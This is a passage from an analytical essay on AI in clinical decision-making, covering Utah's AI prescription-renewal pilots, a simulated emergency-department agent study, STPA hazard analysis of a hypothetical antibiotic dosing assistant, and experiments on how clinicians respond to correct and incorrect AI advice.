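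The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a stricter standard for a second pilot, in which the company Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures would fall short on either way of counting, although Legion's short list of drugs should make agreement easier.

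These results also come from a supervised system, with physicians still reviewing every renewal about seven months in. The evidence from before the launch is even less direct. Doctronic cited a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, which is a different job from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit.

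More recent figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), using data journalists obtained from the state, reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic does not say how many renewals were reviewed, so an error rate cannot be calculated from these 13 cases.

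### A language model over a six-hour shift

The argument for relying on software because people tire depends on software performing as well late in a long task as at the start. An insulin algorithm does, since it runs the same calculation at midnight as at noon. This is less clear for an agent built on a language model, which chooses one action after another while its record of earlier events keeps growing.

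Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, tested such agents in a simulated emergency department with four beds, six nurses and one physician. Patients arrived throughout a six-hour shift, and their conditions changed while they waited. The agent had to order tests, treat people and decide where each should go next. It handled 120 patients across ten shifts, and another language model graded its work from 1 to 5.

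The standard agent used Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, with a handwritten manual. It scored 4.39 for diagnosis but only 2.94 for carrying out critical actions. It gave no disease-specific treatment to 19% of the patients it had diagnosed correctly. One simulated patient had atrial flutter, a fast and abnormal heart rhythm. The agent identified it and ordered fluids and a blood thinner, but nothing to slow the heart, and the patient got worse.

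Its work also got worse during the shift. The manual required it to treat patients before sending them on, but the share of patients it sent on after at most one treatment order rose from 16% in the first two hours to 57% in the last two.

Yuan and colleagues then kept the model and changed the system around it. They added a second program that rewrote the manual between shifts, gave the agent a library of treatment guidance, and used three smaller agents to choose the next patient, form the diagnosis and spot missing treatments. With the same patients arriving in the same order, the figure rose only from 10% to 12%. The score for critical actions rose to 3.67, and a gain of about 0.6 remained on 48 patients whose shifts had not been used to rewrite the manual.

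Each version ran only once on each shift, and no clinicians checked the grades. Newer models may also drift less. But an agent can evidently do well on single cases and still neglect patients five hours into a shift, so a hospital that wants to replace tired reviewers with an agent should test it over a full shift.

### Cases the limits do not anticipate

The most common objection to automatic control is that it fails on unusual patients. A rule can trigger escalation only when the system has the relevant information. Researchers made this point about the Utah pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not that their kidneys have begun to fail. A physician who reviews only what the AI gathered will miss this too, so high agreement between the physician and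 the AI gives little reassurance.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it. The board argues that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state replies that many renewals already happen without such an assessment. For example, Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so for some patients the alternative to an AI renewal may be going without the drug. It also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, though nobody knows how many of those deaths a renewal service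 would prevent.

The office admits that its comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or book a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline. It justified this partly by saying that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the office seems not to have been fully sure of this, because the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results for three listed drugs that prevent blood clots, and a recent blood test for a diuretic.

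### Who answers for an automatic decision

When a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient knows who is responsible. Utah tries to preserve this accountability by issuing each AI renewal under a licensed physician's name. But under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division will not discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. The named physician is therefore less accountable than they appear to be.

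Patients can still sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service were another obstacle. In May the office objected to a clause denying liability for malpractice and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

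Supporters of automation can fairly call this a gap in the law that legislators could close by making the company liable. That would compensate patients and give the company a reason to be careful. But it would not give anyone the knowledge to stop a particular bad renewal, which people also want a responsible clinician to do.

### Loss of clinical skill

Automation may also weaken the dosing skills of the prescribers who serve as its fallback. If the dosing assistant handles all the ordinary patients, prescribers get less practice, yet the hospital still calls on them for the hardest cases or when the system is down.

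There is some evidence from colonoscopy that doctors become less skilled at a task after they start using AI for it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. It compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. The result also may not carry over to treatment decisions, because finding growths on a video is a different skill from choosing a dose.

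One reply is that some skills are worth losing if the software is reliable enough, as with long division, but this is harder to accept when a person has to take over if the software fails. Someone whose insulin pump fails still has to know how to inject, and a hospital whose software fails still has patients due for doses. The hospital could have prescribers dose a random share of patients without the assistant, which would keep them in practice for outages and show how well they do on their own. But if the assistant is better, those patients would get worse dosing.

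## The case for analysing the whole system of control

A hospital could train its prescribers well, buy a good monitor and still give the swollen patient 920 mg. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleagues think hospitals should look for such problems before a patient is harmed, by examining how people and programs control one another.

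### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers have traditionally divided a system into parts, estimated how often each part fails, and combined the results. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, a team goes through the components or steps one at a time and asks what would happen if each went wrong. Leveson and Thomas explain that this approach works only if the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. Those assumptions fit older electromechanical equipment well enough, but they fit poorly in a hospital where the software reads a record that the prescriber writes, and the prescriber then reads the software's output.

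One example comes from a ferry service in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so every device worked as designed and disabled its car. Nobody could drive the rental cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until it could find enough tow trucks.

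Leveson's theory of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system. In this theory, accidents happen when the people or mechanisms controlling the system don't keep it within certain limits. A broken part is one way to lose control, so the theory covers ordinary failures too. Almost any accident can be described afterwards as inadequate control, so a better test than fitting past accidents is whether STPA, the method built on the theory, helps people find problems in advance.

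The theory also changes what counts as dangerous. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues point out in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* that prescribing a drug becomes a hazard when the patient is allergic to it. A tester who examines only the prescribing software will miss this hazard because it depends on the patient. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly notes that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

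### Losses and hazards

An STPA analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the hypothetical antibiotic (the numbers are again invented and are not clinical guidance), there are two obvious ones:

- **L1:** The drug damages the patient's kidneys.
- **L2:** The infection survives treatment.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough:

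- **H1:** The drug level is above 15 mg per litre. [L1]
- **H2:** The drug level is below 8 mg per litre while the patient is still infected. [L2]

"The prescriber is distracted" does not belong on this list, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name causes this early tend to overlook less obvious ones.

The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the level must not go above 15". They can add a second constraint for when the first is broken, such as "if the level goes above 15, staff must find out and lower the next dose". With the 920 mg dose, the hospital broke the first constraint and met the second.

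### The control structure

Next, the analysts draw the controllers and the connections between them. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. The table of controllers in the hypothetical hospital already contains most of the information needed for this drawing.

Drawing the control structure can be enough to expose a problem. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback they need, and feedback that goes to people who can't act on it. The hypothetical informatics team, for example, writes rules that change doses but gets only fault reports and logs. The drug levels that would show how its rules affect patients go to the prescriber.

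The dosing assistant's place in the control structure is less obvious. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a program that warns of sepsis in premature infants, and found that its position depended on how the hospital used it. The warning is information for physicians if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the program constrains their decisions and belongs above them. By the same reasoning, a manager who counts rejected doses as delays moves the dosing assistant higher in the structure without changing the software.

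### Four ways an action can be unsafe

The analysts then take each controller's actions and ask how each one could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

1. The controller does not take the action when it is needed.
2. The controller takes the action when it is dangerous to do so.
3. The controller takes the right action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

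The last category applies only to actions that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, although some have subdivisions. For example, a dose has a size, so analysts also have to ask whether it could be too large or too small.

Each entry in the resulting table names the controller, the action, the context that makes the action unsafe, and the hazard it leads to. The context has to be the real situation, not what the controller believes. "Recommends 920 mg when 12 kg of the patient's weight is fluid" is a proper entry. The next step is to work out why the assistant treats the fluid as body weight.

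| Controller | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing assistant | Taken | Recommends 10 mg/kg when the patient takes a drug that slows removal of the antibiotic | H1 |
| Dosing assistant | Too late | Recommends the 21:00 dose at 23:00, when the level has fallen too low | H2 |
| Prescriber | Not taken | Does not reduce the dose when the patient's extra weight is fluid | H1 |
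| Prescriber | Stopped too soon | Ends treatment while the patient is still infected | H2 |
| Pharmacist | Too late | Queries an excessive dose after the nurse has given it | H1 |
| Informatics team | Not taken | Does not update the list of interacting drugs when a drug's code changes | H1 |
| Informatics team | Too early | Puts a dosing rule into use before clinicians have tested it | H1, H2 |

STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts keep an entry in the table even if somebody else would probably catch the mistake. For example, a prescriber might well notice that the assistant has ignored an interacting drug, but might also be too busy to notice. Leveson's approach differs here from the other two views, which both depend on a reviewer or a monitor to stop errors made elsewhere.

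### From an unsafe action to its causes

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could come about. Take the table's first entry, and suppose that a second invented drug slows the removal of the antibiotic so much that the right dose for an 80 kg patient is 600 mg instead of 800 mg. Thomas and colleagues sort scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop the trouble lies:

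- **Controller:** The assistant has a record of the second drug but recommends 800 mg anyway, because very few patients in its training data took both drugs.
- **Feedback path:** The patient takes the second drug, but the assistant receives no entry that it can recognise as that drug.
- **Control path:** The assistant recommends 600 mg and the prescriber approves it, but the nurse works from an old printed schedule and gives 800 mg.
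- **Controlled process:** The patient receives 600 mg, but their kidneys get worse during the day and the level rises above 15 anyway.

A controller may act unsafely because of problems in the controller itself or in the feedback path. Even when it acts safely, problems in the control path or the patient's body can cause a hazard.

The feedback scenario can happen without any failure. Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, analyses a similar case, in which a rule should prompt a laboratory test for patients who have taken a certain drug for some time. The record system's internal code for the drug changes, nobody updates the rule, and the alert stops appearing. Kim lists several causes that involve no failure, including a team that thinks another group has already made the change and a team that takes the absence of alerts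 as a sign that the rule is working.

In the hypothetical hospital, it could go like this:

1. The pharmacy starts buying the second drug from a new supplier. The drug database correctly gives the new product a new code.
2. The informatics team's list of interacting drugs contains only the old code. The team believes that the database staff update the list, but their job covers only the database.
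3. A patient starts taking the second drug, and a nurse records it correctly. The assistant finds no match on the list and recommends 800 mg, as specified.
4. The screen says "no interacting drugs", and the prescriber approves the dose. The pharmacist's interaction alerts run from the same list, so no alert appears.
5. At 20:00 the drug level comes back at 14 × 800/600 = 18.7 mg per litre. The evening prescriber lowers the next dose, assumes that the patient's kidneys are a little weak, and does not file a ticket.

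An analyst who had written this scenario beforehand could have asked the hospital to make one person responsible for the list whenever a code changes. The screen could also display "one drug not recognised" instead of "no interacting drugs", which would give the prescriber a reason to check.

### What an STPA analysis found at the VA

The VA study, which MIT researchers published in September 2025, is the most detailed application of this method to decision support considered here. Thomas and colleagues interviewed an unstated number of subject-matter experts. They concentrated on clinicians, the clinical councils that represent each specialty, the health IT team, and the decision-support software inside one record system, Oracle's Millennium. Their control structure includes the vendor, hospital managers and regulators, but they left these out of the detailed analysis to finish within the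 contract. They also say their lists of unsafe actions and scenarios are not exhaustive.

At the VA, a clinician who wants a new rule asks the clinical council, which decides whether the rule would be useful. The health IT team then decides whether it is feasible and writes it. Once the rule is running, the software applies it to patients' records and shows alerts to clinicians.

Much less information travels back. In the control structure, the small team, the 30-day logs and the reliance on voluntary tickets all contribute to one problem, which is that the people who can change about 4,000 rules seldom find out what those rules are doing. Considered separately, each might look like an ordinary shortage of money. The VA has data on how often rules produce alerts and how often clinicians override them, but no group has the job of studying it. When the VA investigates an injury, the health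 IT team does not receive the findings, even if one of its rules caused the injury.

The rules also have no formal owner, so nobody is responsible for checking whether they still agree with clinical guidelines, work, or have unwanted effects. Many groups assume that the health IT team does this. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced users do some of it informally. Disputes between specialties, such as the one over the dosing-weight rule, are also hard to settle without an owner.

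The VA records why it approved each rule, which Thomas and colleagues say many organisations struggle to do. But it doesn't link that explanation to the running rule, so a programmer who finds an odd rule years later can't easily tell whether the oddity is deliberate.

About a third of the rules come from the vendor, and some are several versions out of date, partly because the vendor does not reliably announce new versions. The health IT team writes extra rules to fill the gaps, and the vendor's next update can conflict with them.

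Some of the unsafe actions on the researchers' list concern doses. The software may erase a complex dose if the user switches tabs before finishing the order, or recommend a wrong dose if the user types a decimal without a leading zero. If a clinician types a drug's name into a free-text note, the interaction rules may miss it. Thomas and colleagues do not estimate how often these failures happen or how many patients they harm.

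#### An override rate of 90%

Clinicians at the VA overrode about 90% of alerts, but this figure doesn't measure how often they rejected what the software told them. It includes purely informational alerts with a single button marked "OK", so a clinician who reads one, agrees with it and clicks the button is counted as having overridden it.

This makes the real override rate impossible to work out from the total. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alerts count as overrides. If 600 alerts had only an "OK" button, clinicians overrode 300 of the other 400, or 75%. If 800 had only an "OK" button, they overrode 100 of the other 200, or 50%. Thomas and colleagues still take the figure as a sign that alerts get in the way of care. That seems fair, since an alert that needs no decision is still an interruption and may contribute to alert fatigue. But a hospital shouldn't use the figure to judge whether its clinicians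 are good at rejecting bad advice.

### From written rules to learned models

The VA study's findings about the organisation apply well to the dosing assistant, even though the study is mainly about rules that people wrote and the assistant is a model that learned from data. The assistant also needs an owner, and someone should tell its vendor when an investigation connects the assistant to an injury. Its logs would have to be kept longer than the VA's, because a vendor that retrains every six months could not compare two versions using 30 days of records.

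Other findings apply less well to predictive models. Thomas and colleagues want the VA to link each rule to the reason for it, but a predictive model's individual parameters have no recorded reasons. Retraining a model can also change the recommendations for all patients at once, rather than just those covered by a single rule.

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA needs major changes for machine learning. Besides the sepsis warning, they analysed a group of image generators and an insulin-dosing program that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The steps worked with a few adaptations. The main limit was that developers choose the training data and the type of model but do not control what the model learns, so analysing the model alone would be of little use.

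Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) try to address this experimentally in *RL-STPA*. Because they can't divide a trained model into separate commands, they divide its task into phases. They disturb the model's inputs in each phase, look for conditions in which it acts dangerously, and estimate how likely those conditions are. Developers use the results to limit where the model may operate and to retrain it. They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone, with separate phases for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. The method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

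A vendor could test the dosing assistant in a similar way, on simulated patients with late creatinine results, retained fluid or a drug with an unfamiliar code. But someone has to think of retained fluid before simulating it, so the vendor would still need a table of unsafe actions to help choose the test cases.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It applies STPA to the clinician's use of diagnostic software and deliberately excludes poor data and faulty algorithms. This allows a close study of over-reliance and confusing explanations, but an analysis with the same limits would miss the outdated drug code.

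### A long list without probabilities

STPA lists ways that things could go wrong without estimating how likely each one is, so a hospital that can't fix everything may find it hard to use. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 published analyses, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. Teams that use FMEA typically score each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get a priority. One of the 62 studies applied both methods to radiosurgery. The FMEA identified 132 failure modes, eight of them rated high-risk. The STPA identified 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios but did not rank them.

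Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities make sense for random failures, but software errors and human decisions aren't random. They also think the estimates can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. They suggest ranking results by the seriousness of the losses they lead to.

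It would be odd to give the weight rule a failure rate, since it will produce an overdose whenever a patient has retained enough fluid. But the hospital can count how many such patients it treats each year. Suppose that two scenarios both end in kidney damage, one for 30 patients a year and the other for one patient every ten years. Ranking by loss treats them as equal. An informatics team with time for only one repair should choose the first, and STPA does not prevent it from counting patients once the analysts have found the scenarios.

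### Dependence on the analysts

Two teams can apply STPA to the same hospital and identify different risks. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the other method found and many more. Other researchers have reported less favourable results. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* compared STPA with two other methods that look at whole systems. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them. Hulme, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, reports similarly moderate results for CAST, a related method for investigating accidents.

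STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme), which tested four methods against a benchmark analysis. STPA found the largest share of the real risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, a different analyst applied each method, so the result could partly reflect differences in the analysts' skill.

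Even published analyses depart from the handbook. Hagiwara and colleagues list a clinician's over-reliance on the software as a hazard, although by Leveson and Thomas's definition it is a cause. Analysts who start from over-reliance will look for ways to make clinicians more sceptical, and may not ask what happens when the record gives a suitably sceptical clinician an incorrect weight for the patient.

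Part of the problem is that the analysis requires expertise. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), a thesis that Leveson supervised, warns that analysts without training in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) may miss critical interactions. To address this, Harrington provides prompts for writing scenarios about people. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), the researchers thought STPA too complex for their participants, so the participants only mapped the system and the researchers did the full analysis.

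A hospital might get better results by combining several people's analyses. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method and found that individuals performed poorly, but that pooling their analyses significantly improved validity. A prescriber, a pharmacist, a nurse and a programmer could write scenarios for the dosing assistant separately and then merge them. The nurse would be more likely to think of retained fluid, and the programmer would be more likely to think of drug codes.

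Language models can do some of the work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards for under $2, then worked with a human supervisor to merge them into 50. Leveson and Thomas advise having no more than about ten. Newer models may be better at choosing the hazards that matter, but for a system that recommends drug doses, someone who knows the ward would still have to check the choice.

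### Whether patients do better

There is little evidence that STPA improves what happens to patients. Leveson and colleagues say that demonstrations in radiotherapy, anaesthesia, medication administration and other areas have proved that modern hazard analysis works in healthcare, but a team can find a hazard without preventing harm. The radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed report hazards and recommendations, and two of the STPA studies listed no countermeasures. The FMEA studies have the same weakness, so it is not a reason to prefer the older method.

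Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the recommendations also tended to add to the department's workload. If an analysis of the dosing assistant leads the hospital to give the prescriber three more things to check in 45 seconds, it may have made review worse. Correcting the weight rule would take the informatics team some time once and add no work for the prescriber.

Thomas and colleagues argue that early analysis saves money, citing an estimate that fixing an error can cost over 1,500 times as much once a system is in operation as it does while engineers are writing the requirements. That figure comes from a 2004 study of engineering projects, so it is weak evidence of what a hospital would save. Leveson and colleagues accept that hazard analysis will sometimes miss things. After an accident, they want investigators to return to the analysis and find out where it went wrong. A hospital that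 kept its list of scenarios could then tell whether its analysts had overlooked the cause of an injury, or had found it but nobody had fixed it.

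## Whether clinicians reject bad advice and accept good advice

The arithmetic behind clinician review used invented rates for how often prescribers fail to catch unsafe advice and how often they change sound advice for the worse. Researchers have tried to measure what clinicians actually do, usually with simulated patients and advice that the researchers wrote or altered. Their results differ widely, partly because some studies made the bad advice much easier to recognise than others did.

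### A simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more realistic experiments. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin beside a working monitor, and a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation on a screen and could change their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

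Instead of using a real AI, the researchers wrote four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones for each physician. They made the unsafe ones extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when the team tested the cases on other doctors beforehand.

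Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% given in the abstract for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice, which is plausible, though no senior doctor took part at that point. The difference between the two figures matters most for junior physicians. They asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians, but may have nobody to ask on a night shift.

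In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed a recommendation they had been about to stop.

Stopping a recommendation is not the same as being unaffected by it. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each physician moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

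A prescriber who planned 800 mg, saw a recommendation of 920 mg and ordered 860 mg would score 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. The physicians' scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. With only 38 physicians, the study could have missed a real difference, but the result still suggests that rejecting unsafe advice does not always protect the patient from it. If 800 mg was the right dose in the example, the patient gets 60 mg too much even though the prescriber rejected 920 mg.

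Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for nineteen of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. Perhaps they recognised the danger from the dose alone. That would work for an absurd dose, but the hypothetical 920 mg looks ordinary for someone who weighs 92 kg.

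The setting also favoured the physicians. They had about seven minutes per patient, were under no pressure to hurry, and had settled on their own doses before seeing the advice. The researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively, which gave them a reason to be suspicious of it. Festor and colleagues warn that using such extreme doses could have inflated the share of them that physicians stopped.

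### The same rates applied to 1,000 doses

Suppose the hypothetical dosing assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 2% of them unsafe, and the prescribers behave like the Imperial physicians. Using the 92% and 29% figures:

| | 20 unsafe recommendations | 980 sound recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers reject | 18.4 | 284.2 |
| Prescribers approve | 1.6 | 695.8 |

The prescribers let 1.6 unsafe doses through, slightly fewer than the two in the original example. But they reject about 303 recommendations to achieve this, and only 18.4 of those, or 6%, are unsafe.

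In the simulation, about 60% of the rejections were correct. The physicians in the table are no worse at telling safe from unsafe advice, but they see far less unsafe advice. Only 2% of the dosing assistant's recommendations are unsafe, compared with a third in the simulation. When bad advice is this rare, most rejections are of good advice, even if physicians reject only a modest share of it.

The 92% and the 29% are not quite comparable, because only the first includes requests for a senior opinion. If only outright stops count, 3.4 unsafe doses get through and 5.5% of rejections are correct. If requests count in both figures, the prescribers stop or refer at least 36% of the sound recommendations, because that is how often the physicians asked for help after seeing safe advice. At most 5% of all stops and referrals are then correct, so the choice of figures changes the conclusion little.

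The harm from the 284 mistaken rejections depends on what the prescribers order instead. If they order 790 mg instead of 800 mg, they lose only time. At five minutes each, all 303 rejections would take about 25 hours. But if they replace more than about 6.5% of the 284 sound doses (18.4 doses) with harmful ones, they cause more harmful orders than they prevent.

It is also a little unfair to call all 284 of them mistakes, because doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis. The Imperial physicians chose very different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice. Some of those who stopped a "safe" recommendation probably had a reasonable alternative in mind.

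#### Why one rate is not enough

A hospital that reports only how many errors its prescribers catch can improve that figure by making them more suspicious, since a prescriber who rejects everything catches every unsafe dose. The same problem arises when a vendor reports only how often prescribers accept its advice. It can raise that rate by making them less suspicious, and those who approve everything will never reject a sound dose.

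*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how clinicians responded to both correct and incorrect AI advice. Clinicians made a diagnosis from images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In those cases, they were right 96% of the time when they switched to the AI's answer, but only 32% of the time when they rejected it. Overall, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. More scepticism would probably have made them less accurate here.

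Asking clinicians how much they trust advice does not replace observing whether they follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

The rates at which clinicians reject bad advice and accept good advice don't show how often they change a recommendation. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when an AI system is useful to clinicians. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument with an experiment. The researchers first checked an AI system's recommendations against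 the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then presented six complex decisions to 228 US critical-care physicians.

Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, the figure would have been only 31.8%. The researchers think the weak advice helped by prompting physicians to reconsider, and that they then adapted it. This is the most encouraging result for clinician review, and it comes from one of the few studies that concern treatment. But the 24.5-point difference is between the physicians' choices and the advice itself, so it does not show that they did better than they would have done with no advice.

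### The dispute over automation bias

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

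Three doctors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with errors 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the group with errors lost an average of about 28 points on each. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

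The researchers concluded that the errors had induced automation bias. Zwaan and colleagues object that the trial shows only the effect of wrong information. A physician who consults a textbook with a misprint will also do worse than one whose copy is correct, but that isn't evidence of a bias toward textbooks. To show that people over-rely on advice because a machine gave it, a researcher would need to test whether they follow the same wrong advice less often when it comes from another source, such as a colleague.

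Because both groups received advice, the trial also cannot separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. If, hypothetically, these physicians would have scored 74% on their own, good advice raised their score by 11 points and bad advice hardly lowered it. If they would have scored 84%, bad advice caused nearly all of the gap. Earlier work does not settle the question either, but it shows that good advice does not always help physicians. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a language model did not improve the reasoning of 50 physicians, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher.

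The same problem affects a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Wrong suggestions did far more damage than at Imperial. One likely reason is that grading a mammogram requires fine judgement, so a slightly wrong grade does not look absurd.

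#### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

Hiding the AI's answers from some clinicians can help separate over-reliance from errors caused by difficult cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw an incorrect suggestion made the matching error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who could not see the suggestion made the same error as the hidden AI in 19 of 47 (40%). Since physicians often made the AI's errors without seeing its answers, counting every matching error as automation bias would overstate the suggestion's effect. The suggestion accounted for perhaps 17 of the 57 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

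*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports much worse results for reviewers, from an experiment at Ohio State University that also included people working without AI. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both.

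When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53–67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96–120% worse, and consistently mistook emergencies for stable patients and vice versa. These were often cases that nurses without AI found easy, so the program's mistakes cancelled out the participants' strengths.

The notes didn't help much, even when the data they pointed to contradicted the AI's prediction. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes. Further analyses by Rayo and his colleagues suggest that participants were still making the decisions themselves but could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

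Most participants were undergraduates, and they rated their concern from a screen and could not examine anyone. The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, so they reflect a bad case rather than an average one. Still, the comparison with unaided work shows that misleading advice did harm, which the Pakistani trial could not show.

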